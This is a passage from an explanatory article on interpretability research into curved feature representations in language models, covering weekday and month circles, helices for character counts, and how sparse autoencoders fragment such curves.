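The test found irregularities at only about one token in a thousand, but one clear exception is enough to refute the hypothesis for a whole vocabulary. Tokens that pass may still be irregular, because the test can miss weaker changes. The result depends on a curvature limit that Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

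Some of the irregular tokens have several meanings ("monitor" can be a noun or a verb), and others are word fragments or can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with such tokens to produce less stable answers, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities can carry through to a model's output. They leave it to future experiments to measure whether the answers vary more.

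The test covers only token embeddings, before any layer has combined tokens with their context. Its result is evidence against a single smooth surface through the whole vocabulary. A few related tokens can still form a simple shape in some of the embedding's directions, and activations in later layers can also form simple shapes.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one direction. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other through x² + y² = 1, and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. Latitude and longitude span a plane but can vary independently, so they count as two separate features. Dog breeds don't qualify either, because they exclude each other and each breed can have its own direction.

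The researchers grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then scored how hard each cluster was to split into simpler features. In three high-scoring clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

A model could contain a circle without using it. GPT-2 is an example, since it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. On 144 similar problems about months, Mistral solved 125 and Llama solved 143.

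Engels and colleagues then altered the circles in the two more capable models. They first fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

where a is the number of the day. Next they moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. Two numbers were therefore nearly enough to tell the model which day the problem started from. When the researchers tried positions all over the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

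The sparse autoencoder found its circle without using these problems, and that circle also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, its effect was about three quarters as large as the fitted circle's. This makes it less likely that the fitting procedure created the circle.

These experiments show that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds two days by moving two places around it. A later study by Feucht and colleagues, *Arithmetic in the wild* (2026), concludes that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. The two findings are compatible if the model reads the day from the circle and then adds in base 10.

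### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also found signs that the weekday circle is continuous. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the model uses the positions between days.

They found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day's position on the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the ring, computed from the difference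 between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position on the ring.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed close to the angle of one of the days and moved towards the centre, rather than taking an angle between the two. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the representations of all seven days together, which accounted for most of their apparent spread into the gaps between days. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

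Finally, Gupta and colleagues moved the representation around the ring at a steady speed in layer 2 and measured the effect on activations in layer 28. These activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle, but acknowledge that its tendency to predict weekday names explains part of this pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or other quantities that vary continuously.

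Persistent homology could not have settled whether the model uses the positions between the points, because it produces one long bar both for seven evenly spaced points on a circle and for a densely sampled circle. With seven points and a radius of 1, the loop appears at a distance of 0.87 and disappears at 1.95. With dense sampling, it lasts from near 0 to about 1.73.

### Turning one curve against another

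A character count can take many more values than a day of the week. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to predict where each line will end, so it needs to compare the number of characters already in the line with the line's width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a model does this. They found that the model represents both numbers as positions along curves, and that attention heads compare them by rotating one curve relative to the other.

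A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees on a circle, so that a count of c lies at an angle of 2c degrees and a line width of w at 2w degrees. An attention head scores two vectors by their dot product, which here is

cos(2w° - 2c°).

This score is largest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count's curve forward by 20 degrees, the score becomes cos(2w° - 2c° - 20°), which is largest when 10 characters remain. For a width of 80, the score is 1 at a count of 70, 0.94 at 80 and 0.77 at 50. One head therefore gives only a rough estimate, but several heads with different rotations could locate the end of the line more precisely. The model could then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

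A plain circle would give the same position to counts that are a full turn apart. A helix avoids this because it also rises steadily along an axis. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measures how well a helix fits a model's representations of character counts. The helix fit well only over a limited range, explaining 69% of the variation in the representations for counts between 20 and 150 but only 18% for counts between 20 and 300.

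A closer fit to the helix also didn't guarantee better counting. Fine-tuning the model directly on line-breaking left an error of 4.6 characters, and the helix explained 73% of the variation between 20 and 150 characters. Fine-tuning it to follow an ideal helix raised the fit to 93%, but the error was 7.3 characters. Setting the helix's three directions to zero in layer 5 changed the error little for lines within the usual range of widths but increased it for wider lines. This suggests that the model has other information about the count on lines of ordinary width.

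### Why sparse autoencoders split curves

A sparse autoencoder has to represent each activation using as few directions as possible, added only in positive amounts. Four directions (right, left, up and down) can represent a circle exactly, but most points on it need two of them at once. If the autoencoder instead learns many directions around the circle, each covering a short arc, it can approximate each point with just one.

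With n directions evenly spaced around a circle, any point on the circle is at most 180°/n from the nearest one. Using that direction alone leaves an error of at most sin(180°/n) times the radius, or 0.43 times the radius for seven directions and 0.13 for 24. A larger autoencoder can therefore describe the circle more accurately by cutting it into more pieces, and a person who reads the pieces one at a time may never notice the circle. This matches Goodfire's example of a rhyme surface that a sparse autoencoder split into 23 features.

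The pieces still contain enough information to recover the shape. Neighbouring directions in a set of 24 are 15 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Engels and colleagues used this similarity to group directions into clusters. Their method works best if the autoencoder is large enough to describe the curve well and unrelated features don't happen to have similar directions. *Do sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds?* (Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) treats the recovery of whole manifolds as a goal in itself.

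Another option is to train each feature to respond only to inputs that lie close together. Sparsity limits how many inputs a feature responds to, but those inputs can still be unrelated. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that also requires them to be close together. If the data form a circle, each feature then has to cover one unbroken arc. On the token embeddings of BERT, an older language model, this produced various features, including ones for years, family relationships and place names. Requiring positive values without the penalty produced almost no readable features.

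### How researchers find such curves

In most searches, researchers start with a variable they already suspect the model represents. They write prompts that differ only in that variable, average the activations for each value and look for a few directions in which the averages form a simple shape. Gupta and colleagues, for example, built their main weekday ring from 140 prompts, made by putting each of the seven days into 20 sentence templates.

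Finding a curve that represents one variable is much easier than describing a whole data manifold, which earlier attempts failed to do. A curve needs few samples because its intrinsic dimension is 1. Researchers can also draw the curve, label its points with the variable's values and test its role by moving an activation along it. No comparable test exists for a hole in a cloud of prompts, because nobody knows what moving around the hole would change.

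Each curve describes only one of the variables in an activation. Its shape may also come from regularities in the training text. Months that are close in the year, for instance, may tend to appear in similar contexts. Researchers therefore still need interventions to learn whether the model uses the curve.

Nobody has counted how many such curves a language model contains. Gupta and colleagues list reports of helices for numbers and structured representations for places, colours and degrees of belief, in addition to those for days, months and years. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and found only three circles they could interpret. They do not know whether curved features are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions, whether clustering misses them, or whether people fail to recognise what some high-scoring clusters represent.
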